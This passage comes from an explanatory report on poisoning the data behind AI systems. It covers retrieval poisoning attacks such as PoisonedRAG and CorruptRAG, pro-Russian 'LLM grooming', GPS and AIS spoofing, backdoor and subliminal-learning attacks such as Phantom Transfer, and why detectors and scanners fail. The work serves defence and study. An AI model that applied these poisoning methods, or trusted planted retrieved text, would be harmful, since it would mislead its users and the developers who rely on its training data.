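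False material gains influence again in step 4, where the model receives a ministry's statement and a stranger's blog post as the same kind of text. *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a filter for poisoned passages, states that RAG trusts retrieved evidence by default. A false passage also stays in the index, so it can affect answers to later questions, including those from other users.

### Five planted texts among millions

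Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, first systematically demonstrated such an attack on language models. Their attacker picks a question and a false answer, but cannot see the document store or use the model. For the attack to work, the system must retrieve the planted text for that question, and the model must give the false answer after reading it.

Zou and colleagues met these conditions with two pieces of text. They had GPT-4 write a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer, and rewrite it until a model that read only this passage gave that answer. This took at most two or three attempts on average. They then put the question itself in front of the passage to make the combined text closely resemble the question.

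They planted five such texts for each of 100 questions in each of three document stores. The systems retrieved five passages per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the results were:

| Document store | Texts in the store | Questions answered with the planted falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 99% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 91% |

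The success rates were between 88% and 99% across all eight models in the experiment, including GPT-4. Both the question and the false passage in the planted text contributed to the result. On Natural Questions, planting the question alone filled all five places but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. Planting the false passage alone filled about half the places and produced the false answer 69% of the time.

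The size of the store offers little protection because the planted texts compete only with passages on the same subject. But the experiment also favoured the attacker. With five planted texts and five passages retrieved, 96% of the passages the model read on Natural Questions were false, so it had almost nothing to compare them with. A careful person given the same five passages might well have given the same answer.

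### One planted text among honest ones

An attack is harder when the attacker plants only one text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced an attack of this kind, CorruptRAG. The planted text mentions the correct answer, dismisses it as outdated and claims that the latest data support the false one. This wording is meant to discredit any accurate passages retrieved with it.

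Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tried this on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model of the generation after those that Zou and colleagues used. Korn took 921 questions for which ordinary retrieval found a correct passage, and planted one false text for each. There were four systems, all with the same model:

- A plain system read ten passages and answered.
- An agent could search again, with different words, before answering.
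- A recursive system took in every passage from the relevant Wikipedia articles, typically about 2,600, and wrote small programs to search and compare them.
- A debating system gave each of ten passages to a separate copy of the model, and the copies then argued about the answer.

Korn also planted an ordinary false passage, without the question in front or the claim about outdated sources. Such a passage resembles an honest mistake in a document store. The figures below cover only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. The middle column is further limited to cases in which the system retrieved the false passage.

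| System | Ordinary false passage | CorruptRAG text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Recursive | 16.1% | 24.4% |
| Debating | 44.7% | 45.5% |

The plain system retrieved the ordinary passage for about 61.5% of questions, so its overall chance of a false answer was roughly

$$0.615\times0.493\approx0.30 .$$

It retrieved the CorruptRAG text almost every time. Better retrieval alone would have raised the success rate from 30% to about 49%. The rest of the rise, to 82%, seems to come from the claims in the text. Korn found that the wording contributed more than the retrieval in every system except the debating one.

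With the same model, the system's design made a difference of nearly 58 percentage points, which is encouraging. However, the recursive system read far more genuine text than the others, and Korn could not tell whether its method of comparison helped or the false passage was outnumbered. The attacker also did not adapt the text to each system. An attacker who expected an agent to search again could plant a second text for the second search. *Architecture Matters* is a single-author preprint. Its questions can be answered from Wikipedia, and the model probably already knew many of the answers. It would not already know the answer to an analyst's question about a new missile unit.

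### Answering from each document separately

If the model reads all ten passages together, a false one can discredit the other nine. RobustRAG, a defence built by Xiang and colleagues, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a false passage can change only one of the ten answers.

For a multiple-choice question, the system takes a vote. An attacker who plants $k'$ passages among $k$ pushes out at most $k'$ honest ones, so $k-k'$ honest passages remain. The attacker can add at most $k'$ votes to the runner-up. The winner is therefore safe if

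$$\text{votes for the winner}-\text{votes for the runner-up}>k',$$

counting only the remaining honest passages. Suppose one of ten passages is false and the other nine give five votes for base A, three for base B and one "I don't know". The lead is two, so no possible text in the tenth passage can change the result. With four votes against three, the lead is only one and there is no guarantee.

Written answers can't be counted by exact wording, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" are the same answer. RobustRAG limits the effect of any one passage on a written answer in one of two ways. It can extract keywords from each separate answer, keep those that appear often enough, and ask the model to write a final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages. It can instead add up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next word when it reads each passage separately.

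Xiang and colleagues report the following results for Llama-2-7B, an older open model from Meta. They used a vote for multiple-choice questions and keywords for other tasks. The guarantee covers one false passage in ten, whatever it contains and however much the attacker knows about the defence.

| Task | No defence, no attack | Defence, no attack | Guaranteed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, news | 79% | 78% | 69% |
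| Short answers, news | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers, Wikipedia | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The defence reduces accuracy slightly on short questions and by about ten points on longer texts. It also made answers between 1.16 and 3.65 times slower on another model of the same size. The guaranteed figures, which are worst cases, are much lower than the accuracy without an attack, because many questions have too few passages that contain the answer. Under a PoisonedRAG attack with one planted text, the system still answered 64% of the short news questions correctly. These tests used 100 questions per task, and 50 for the biographies.

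The guarantee holds only if useful honest passages outnumber the false ones, so it fails if an attacker supplies five passages out of ten. It does not cover honest passages that are wrong, so nine outdated articles would outvote one recent report. The method is also unsuited to questions whose answer is spread over several documents, for instance when one report names the brigade's commander and another gives the commander's place of work.

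The debating system in Korn's test also begins with separate readings, but its copies of the model then see one another's answers. Text derived from the false passage can influence all ten copies, so the voting proof no longer applies. When no document was false, Korn's version gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions, while each of the other systems answered about 92% correctly. Korn's version differed from the original design in some respects, which may partly explain this result.

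### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, is the largest suspected attempt to influence what chatbots read. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024. The network published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The developers of the language model described in that paper removed the network's sites from its training data.

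The sites seem to be meant for machines rather than people. The American Sunlight Project, a campaign group, suspected this because it found them so hard to use, according to its *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, and it calls the tactic "LLM grooming". The German broadcaster NDR reached a similar view of the German site after analysing hundreds of thousands of its articles, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. But chatbots cited the network in only two of NDR's 30 test queries.

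How often it works is disputed. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* adds that the chatbots debunked the claims in 48.2% of cases and were inconclusive in 18.2%.

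In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not release all its prompts or its rules for classifying answers, and that it used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. They ran a partial replication in April 2025 with five NewsGuard prompts and eight of their own. Only 5% of answers supported the false claims, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning.

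Later audits again used different questions. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, published its audit in *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), and The Insider reports the rates. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the EU has sanctioned. The most recent audit, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), looked for topics that mainstream outlets had hardly covered.

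| Audit | Systems | Questions | What the auditors counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots | 15 false stories from the network | Repeated the claim | 33% |
| Misinformation Review, April 2025 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot, Grok-2 | 13 prompts, 416 answers | Supported the claim | 5% |
| ISD, October 2025 | Several, including ChatGPT | Ukraine and NATO, in neutral to manipulative wording | Cited a Russian state-linked source | 18% |
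| Demos, July 2026 | Five models | Claims from one sanctioned organisation, 3,000 answers | Supported or amplified the claim | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | Topics with little mainstream coverage, 128 answers each | Repeated contested or false claims | 70% and 71% |

These rates do not form a trend. GDI's 70% comes from topics chosen because they lacked good coverage, and includes claims that are contested but not known to be false. ISD counted citations, and a chatbot may cite a source to reject it. Question wording had a large effect in ISD's audit, where the chatbots cited Russian sources for 11% of neutral questions and 24% of manipulative ones.

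The first two audits are closer in time and subject, but the difference between their results is still hard to explain. Each prompt in the replication produced 32 answers, so the five NewsGuard prompts produced 160. Even if all 21 answers that supported a false claim had come from those five, the rate would be 13%, so adding easier questions cannot explain the whole gap. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots and more stories, and without its full prompts nobody can work out how much each difference contributed.

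The replication collected 416 answers, but most of the repetitions add little information because three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same answer each time. It also used only thirteen prompts, a small sample for estimating a rate for Russian disinformation in general.

### Deliberate influence or a lack of better pages

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published little. Their prompts fell into three groups:

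| Prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Three broad claims that major outlets had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Five from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 |
| Five matching very specific Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions. The results are evidence against the idea that millions of articles can shift answers on well-covered topics. But an attacker who plants pages for a search system would also succeed mainly on topics with few genuine pages. The pattern in the table fits both explanations, so it can't be used to choose between them.

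Riddle likewise argues that the two sets of findings are compatible, because propaganda does best when reliable information is scarce. Lawfare describes both accidental repetition of widely copied stories and deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create a data void on purpose, for instance by inventing a scandal that no newspaper has reason to cover. In that case, the campaign puts the false story online, and the chatbot finds it because there are no better pages.

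The presence of false claims in search results does not show that a model learned them in training, the route discussed in the previous section. All four chatbots in the replication could search the web and determined when to do so, according to its methodological appendix. A cleaner test would put the same questions to the same model with search switched off. If the false answers disappeared, that would indicate that retrieval was the cause. Publishing an accurate page on a neglected topic and asking again would show how much the lack of accurate pages had contributed.

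Some audits also detect effects unrelated to planted pages. 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне* describes an audit by the initiative Policy Genome, which put seven Russian narratives to six models in three languages. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, supported the propaganda in two of its seven Russian answers (29%) and in none of its English or Ukrainian ones. Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, wrote a truthful answer about the killings in Bucha and then replaced it with a refusal. The replacement looks like a decision by the operator rather than the result of a lack of good sources.

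The evidence so far indicates that chatbots with web search repeat planted stories, mainly on narrow questions, but nobody has shown a broad effect on the models themselves. The risk to ordinary users may be small. The American Sunlight Project estimates at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month in the EU, but it multiplies several rough figures to get this number, and the audits show that the share of answers affected depends heavily on the questions.

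Intelligence analysts are in a worse position, because they often ask about a minor official, a village or a newly formed unit. On such questions, a defence like RobustRAG may have no majority of accurate sources to rely on. The Pentagon is already adopting commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade outlet. GDI suggests excluding sites that belong to known state actors, which would remove the Pravda domains but not copies of their stories elsewhere. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to the network on Wikipedia pages, which a ban on the Pravda domains would not exclude. A later section covers the related error of counting copied stories as independent reports.

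### False positions from ships and satellites

A sensor reading can be false in the same way as a web page. To prevent collisions, large ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The position normally comes from an onboard satellite-navigation receiver, such as a GPS unit. Someone can therefore falsify either the navigation signal that reaches the ship or the message that leaves it.

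A GPS receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. For satellite $i$ at position $s_i$, the apparent distance is

$$\rho_i=\lVert x-s_i\rVert+c\,b,$$

where $x$ is the receiver's position, $b$ the error of its clock and $c$ the speed of light. Three coordinates and a clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. In *spoofing*, a transmitter sends imitation signals with delays that fit a different position. The real signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily be stronger. A delay of one microsecond adds about 300 metres to an apparent distance. The receiver solves its equations correctly, gets the wrong place, and the ship broadcasts that place in good faith. Jamming is cruder, since it drowns out the signals and usually leaves the receiver with no position at all,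 which a crew will notice.

Falsifying the AIS message is easier, because ordinary AIS messages contain no proof of who sent them. A crew can broadcast a false position for its own ship, and an outsider can broadcast one for a ship that is somewhere else or does not exist.

Suppose a model flags tankers that visit a port under sanctions. One tanker spends two days loading there while its AIS broadcasts show it circling slowly 100 kilometres offshore. The model classifies the tanker as waiting at anchor, which is correct for the track it received. If engineers also use AIS tracks to label ships in satellite pictures, the false track adds wrong labels to a second model's training data.

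Simple checks catch careless spoofing, such as a reported move of 200 kilometres in ten minutes, which would require a ship to travel at 1,200 kilometres an hour. A patient attacker can shift the position slowly instead. Suppose a ship sails at 15 knots and its speed log and compass let the crew estimate its position to within 2% of the distance travelled. After an hour it has covered about 28 kilometres, so the estimate may be off by 560 metres. A false signal that shifts the reported position sideways at 0.1 metres per second has moved it by only 360 metres, which is within the estimate's margin of error. Radar measures the distance to a known headland afresh each time, so its error does not grow. If that error is 50 metres, the radar would start to disagree with the false position after about eight minutes.

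Remote observers can also compare AIS ship tracks with other evidence. In June 2021, AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen leaving Odesa and sailing to within about two nautical miles of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. USNI News reported at the time that live webcams in Odesa showed both ships still at the quay. A model given only the tracks would have reported two NATO warships approaching a Russian base.

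On the open sea, satellite radar can detect a ship's hull through cloud and at night, whatever the ship broadcasts over AIS. If radar shows no hull at the broadcast position, that suggests a false track. A hull with no matching broadcast suggests a ship that has switched its transmitter off. Neither is proof, because many small vessels don't have to carry AIS and radar can miss them. The radar image and the broadcast must also be close in time, because a ship at 12 knots covers 11 kilometres in half an hour, and in a busy strait there may be a dozen hulls within that distance. The second sensor must not depend on the same signal as the first. Another GPS receiver on the same ship would probably follow the same false signals and appear to confirm the position.

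## Why corrupted data are hard to detect

An analyst who doubts a ship's broadcast position can check it against radar. Most documents in a training corpus have no such second source, so a filter has to rely on their content alone.

### The arithmetic of rare poison

Suppose that a corpus contains 100 million documents and that an attacker planted 250 of them, the number that reliably produced a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A filter catches 99% of poisoned documents. Its *false positive rate*, the share of sound documents that it wrongly flags, is 1%. It flags

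$$\underbrace{0.99\times250}_{\text{about 248 poisoned}}+\underbrace{0.01\times99{,}999{,}750}_{\text{about 1,000,000 sound}},$$

so only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned, and two or three poisoned documents remain in the corpus.

Reading the flagged documents at one a minute would take one person about eight years of full-time work. A second filter with the same error rates would reduce them to about 10,000 documents, 245 of them poisoned, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's. Two filters that both react to odd wording will make many of the same mistakes.

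A developer can instead discard everything the filter flags. Losing 1% of a corpus may well be acceptable, but the filter is more likely to flag documents in rare languages or on obscure subjects. These are unusual, as the raised excavator arm was to the railway checker, and they may be the only sources on their subject.

Catching 99% of the poison is harder. Engineers can estimate the filter's false positive rate by running it on text they trust, but they can measure how much poison it catches only for attacks they know about. If the filter catches a share $t$ of the poison, an attacker who wants 250 documents to get through must plant $250/(1-t)$. That is 25,000 documents if $t$ is 99%, 500 if it is 50%, and 266 if it is 6%.

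### What each detector looks for

The simplest detectors look for outliers. One flags examples containing words that are unexpectedly common in the suspect data compared with a trusted collection. Another, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random values and flags examples that end up alone after only a few splits. These methods can catch a strange trigger phrase, but they miss poisoned examples made of ordinary text. Confident learning instead looks for labels that contradict a model's predictions, so it cannot be used on unlabelled text.

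Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction in which the poisoned examples differ together. They first train a network on the suspect data. Inside the network, each picture $x_i$ becomes a list of numbers $R(x_i)$, its *representation*. For all the pictures with one label, they compute the average representation $\bar R$ and the direction $v$ in which the representations vary most. Each picture then gets the score

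$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

They remove the highest-scoring pictures, 1.5 times the maximum number they expect to be poisoned, and train a new network on the rest.

Suppose 5,000 pictures of real trucks and 250 pictures of missile launchers with a painted mark are all labelled "truck". The mark predicts the label very well, so training makes the network respond strongly to it, which shifts the network's internal representations of the 250 launcher pictures in the same direction. Looking for a shared shift in the raw pixels does not work, because ordinary pictures already differ too much from one another.

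Tran and colleagues used the same proportions in CIFAR-10. With 250 poisoned pictures alongside a class's 5,000 genuine ones, the network gave the attacker's answer for about 90% of test pictures with the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary test pictures stayed at 92% to 93%. After they removed the pictures with high scores and retrained the network, its error on triggered pictures was within about one percentage point of a clean network's.

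They also proved a condition under which the scores separate the two groups. If $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share, $\mu$ the average representation of each group and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction, it is enough that

$$\lVert\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poisoned}}\rVert^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

Two groups whose averages are a distance $\Delta$ apart add $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance along the line between them, and $v$ points along that line only if this addition is large compared with $\sigma^2$. The condition given by Tran and colleagues requires a gap of about $11\sigma$ when 5% of a class is poisoned, and about $1{,}550\sigma$ when 250 documents in 100 million are. The method may still work with smaller gaps, since they did not look for the best constant, but it needs a larger gap to find rarer poison.

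An attacker can also make poisoned data harder to spot. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral method on poisoned pictures whose representations lie close to those of clean pictures in the same class. Of 800 pictures, 100 were poisoned. The paper reports that the method flagged 135 pictures, but that for most pairs of classes these included none of the poisoned ones. A random pick of 135 would have included about 17.

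*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) describes a related method, which divides the representations of each class into two groups. A network recognises a real truck by its shape but calls a marked launcher a truck because of the mark, so their representations should form separate clusters. However, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that the method splits every class in two, even a clean one. Engineers therefore need a further test, such as the silhouette score, which is high when examples lie much closer to their own group than to the other. This test can also fail, as *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) shows in a study of backdoor-like weaknesses that nobody had planted. Some sets of clean images scored higher than sets that included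 images exploiting those weaknesses.

Influence methods start from a prediction and look for the training examples behind it. They estimate how much the loss on a test example $z'$ would rise if engineers removed the training example $z$ and retrained:

$$\text{change in loss}\approx\frac1n\,\nabla\ell(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\nabla\ell$ measures how the loss changes with each parameter, and $H$ describes the curvature of the average training loss. For a large model, $H$ is too big to compute exactly, so engineers approximate it. A negative result means the model would do better on $z'$ if it were trained without $z$.

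In the earlier set of 100 nearly identical truck pictures, 30 of them labelled "tank", removing one picture labelled "tank" lowers the predicted tank probability from 0.300 to 29/99, or about 0.293. Removing one labelled "truck" instead raises it to about 0.303. An engineer who knows that the right answer is "truck" can tell from these changes which labels are harmful.

An engineer looking for a backdoor usually has no wrong prediction to start from, because the network makes no unusual errors on typical test examples. Tran and colleagues say this is why influence functions do not directly apply. Each poisoned document also appears to have hardly any influence, because a backdoor planted with 250 documents would probably work almost as well with 249. Influence functions are more promising after an incident, when investigators have an input that set off the backdoor and can estimate the effect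 of removing whole groups of documents, such as everything from one website.

A language model can act as a judge that reads each example and flags anything suspicious. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) first tested this method on known attacks. A judge given no information about the attack caught every example containing the planted word "BadMagick", but it also flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. At that rate it would discard nearly eight million of the 100 million documents. A judge given a description of the attack caught every example in a set about Israeli dishes, while a word-frequency filter caught none. In both cases, the text of the examples contained signs of the poisoning.

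Systems that process images and text together are harder to protect. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, warn that defenders cannot assume they know which kind of input an attacker has tampered with, and that signals that look harmless can be harmful in combination. If a backdoor is triggered only when a vehicle has a certain mark and the accompanying report contains a certain phrase, separate image and text filters may miss it because each checks only half of the trigger.

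### Subliminal learning

All these detectors work only if the poisoned data differ measurably from sound data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues described training data with no visible connection to their effect on the model.

In one experiment, researchers use two copies of a language model, a teacher and a student. They tell the teacher that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune the student on those lists, which never mention cats. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the fine-tuned student sometimes names cats as its favourite animal and answers with cat puns. Researchers have found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in smaller models from Alibaba and Google.

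A short calculation suggests how this could happen. Let teacher and student start with the same parameters, and let a small change $\Delta$ to the teacher's parameters give it the trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to each parameter. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's moves the student's parameters in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$. The part of this movement that points along $\Delta$ is proportional to

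$$\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0 .$$

Imitating the teacher on any subject, including numbers, therefore never moves the student away from the parameter change that produced the trait, and usually moves it closer. The argument applies only loosely to the cat experiment, because there the teacher got the trait from an instruction, which didn't change its parameters.

The calculation also assumes that both models start from the same parameters. Draganov and colleagues note that the effect almost vanished when researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen on data from GPT-4o. "Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact" attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this explanation for the GPT models, because the company does not publish the details of its fine-tuning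 service. If either explanation is right, an outside attacker would have trouble using subliminal learning against a developer whose model and methods differ from the attacker's.

### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues changed the method so that it works between different models. They took the questions from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions with answers, and had a teacher model write new answers. They told the teacher to be concise and to love a chosen target, which was Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom.

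They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the target, such as "Parliament" or "sterling" for the United Kingdom. A language model rated each remaining answer three times for any hint of favour, and they discarded any answer that received a rating above zero. The remaining dataset looked like one for teaching brevity. For example, the answer to a question about converting 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit is "59°".

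The teachers were Google's Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The students were the same two models plus GPT-4.1 Mini and the open model OLMo-2-13B. After training, each student answered 50 variations of "Name your favourite...". Students trained on clean data almost never named the target, but most of those trained on the poisoned data named it often.

The paper counts eleven defences that work on the data, which seems to include a control that removes a random 10% of the examples. The strongest defences included a judge given the target and the exact method, and a program that used another model to paraphrase every answer. The table gives the share of questions on which students trained on data from Gemma-3 named the exact target.

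| Student | Target | Random 10% removed | Informed judge | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The informed judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, and no word-frequency filter flagged more than 5.4%. Filters without inside knowledge had flagged 3.6% to 7.8% of clean data, so the filters could hardly tell poisoned answers from clean ones. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from judging and paraphrasing marginal, but that seems to understate the effect of paraphrasing, which cut mentions of Reagan by GPT-4.1 Mini from 78% to 24%, far more than chance would explain with 50 questions.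 However, paraphrasing did not reliably stop the attack.

They tested the other five defences only on GPT-4.1 Mini. The attack got past spectral signatures, activation clustering, an isolation forest and a refined spectral method called SPECTRE. The fifth defence was a classifier trained on poisoned examples for the same four targets, an advantage no real defender would have. It identified the source of an example about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among five possibilities. Filtering with it reduced mentions of Stalin to zero but did not stop the other three attacks.

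By default, every example in these datasets was poisoned. Spectral signatures and activation clustering are designed to detect a poisoned minority that stands apart from a clean majority, so their failure here is weak evidence about how they would perform on a mix of clean and poisoned examples. The setting is realistic when a developer buys a complete fine-tuning dataset from a dishonest supplier, but much less so when an attacker plants a few pages on the web.

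Mixing in clean data weakened the attack. In smaller tests, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, the same share. A developer could therefore probably weaken this attack by adding a lot of clean data, which would not have stopped the 250-document attack. But poisoning half the data was enough for a backdoor version, in which a student mentioned Catholicism more often when the question also mentioned Reagan. The informed judge and the paraphrasing did not stop that version either.

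Success varied by model and target. GPT-4.1 did not write an effective pro-Stalin dataset, perhaps because its safety training kept it from adopting the role. Of three more student models, Qwen3-14B named Reagan on 96% of the questions and Catholicism on 12%, while Gemma-4-12B named Reagan on 6% and Catholicism on 38%.

Nobody knows which features of the text carry the preference. The informed judge removed one pro-UK answer that listed "Bin liners", the British term for trash bags, among the things people forget for a party. Draganov and colleagues suggest that the remaining answers contain fainter associations of this kind, which models from different companies all learn in pretraining. One of their results is hard to reconcile with this explanation. When they pushed a teacher towards the target by altering its internal activity, it praised the target openly, yet students trained on that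 text mostly picked up less of the preference. They did not test whether human readers could notice a pattern.

Audits of the trained models sometimes found the change. Draganov and colleagues asked the models directly about their preferences and used another model to judge the answers. This method flagged something odd in every evaluation of models with the ordinary attack, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. An automated auditing program could barely tell the attacked models from the clean one. Direct questions worked much less well on models with the backdoor version, because the preference appears mainly when Reagan comes up.

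### TrojAI and the inspection of finished models

Many organisations never see the training data of the models they use. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, therefore started a programme in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its results. NIST and other test teams prepared sets of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted programs to tell them apart. The tests began with image classifiers and later included language models, malware detectors and game-playing agents.

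Most of the detectors used one of two approaches. One, weight analysis, looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the defender has similar clean and backdoored models to compare. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect.

Trigger inversion searches for the trigger itself. For an image classifier $f$ and a class $t$, a typical version looks for the smallest patch that turns pictures of other things into $t$:

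$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\;\sum_i \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot\delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

Here $m$ marks the pixels to replace, $\delta$ holds their new values, $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and the last term penalises large patches. If a patch needs about 400 pixels to make the model label other vehicles as a bus or a tank, but only 12 to make it label them as a truck, the class "truck" probably has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call this approach arguably the most successful in the programme. It takes far more computing power than weight analysis, and the search is harder for text because words, unlike pixel values, cannot change by small amounts.

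Clean models caused many false alarms. A network that has only seen cows on grass may call anything on grass a cow, and a search for triggers will flag the grass as one. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural" trojans. An attacker could exploit them too, so the alarm is not entirely false, but it is not evidence of sabotage. The radar networks that recognised vehicles by the surrounding ground had learned the same kind of shortcut.

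The base-rate problem applies to models as well as documents. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a detector that catches 99% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones will flag about 11 models per 1,000, ten of them clean. Discarding a flagged model is a much greater loss than discarding a web page.

In one test on language models, however, the best detectors from four teams all got a perfect score of 1.0. The programme's score was the probability that a detector rates a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 means guessing. The backdoors in that test were strong, since each trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. When the researchers tried the same four detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

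Twelve models is a small sample. In an earlier round, on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. But a weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who gets many attempts, as with the agents that Hu and colleagues trained.

Reese and colleagues also found that detectors tended to fit the details of each test and were sensitive to changes such as a different learning rate. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem, and so is confirming that the backdoor is gone. The programme did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models or agents based on language models.

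### Scanning language models

In 2026, Microsoft published Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner for detecting backdoors in language models. It relies on models' tendency to memorise their training data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner has a suspect model produce text, collects recurring phrases, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and on its attention, the mechanism that weighs the words in a prompt. Users do not need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance. In a test with backdoors that made models write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of the six models.

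The method is not guaranteed to work, and it suits triggers that are fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested only the scanner's first step, in which the model produces text without a prompt. The backdoor in this test was triggered by a writing style, an obsessive tone about a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced was related to the subject, and it would not have set off the backdoor.

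A scanner may not need the exact trigger to detect a backdoor. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger also set off backdoored models, and the position of the trigger in the prompt hardly mattered. But Souly and colleagues found that similar phrases mostly did not set off their German backdoor. An attacker can also train a model not to react to phrases that resemble the trigger, so a defender cannot rely on them to reveal a backdoor.

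A defender can watch the model's internal activity for signs that a backdoor has fired, rather than search for the trigger. In the TrojAI work, a simple test of this kind separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly when the planted text came straight after the trigger, but its average score was only 0.865 when that text could come later. The researchers also needed triggered inputs to build the test. "Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems" cites other work in which a test built from general examples, without the trigger, scored above 99% on models with a known type of backdoor. The paper cautions that this test might fail on other models or if an attacker trains against it.

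An internal signal that indicates a trigger doesn't necessarily control the resulting behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features indicated almost perfectly whether a prompt contained the trigger but did not control the switch. Suppressing other features stopped it.

### Backdoors that no test can find

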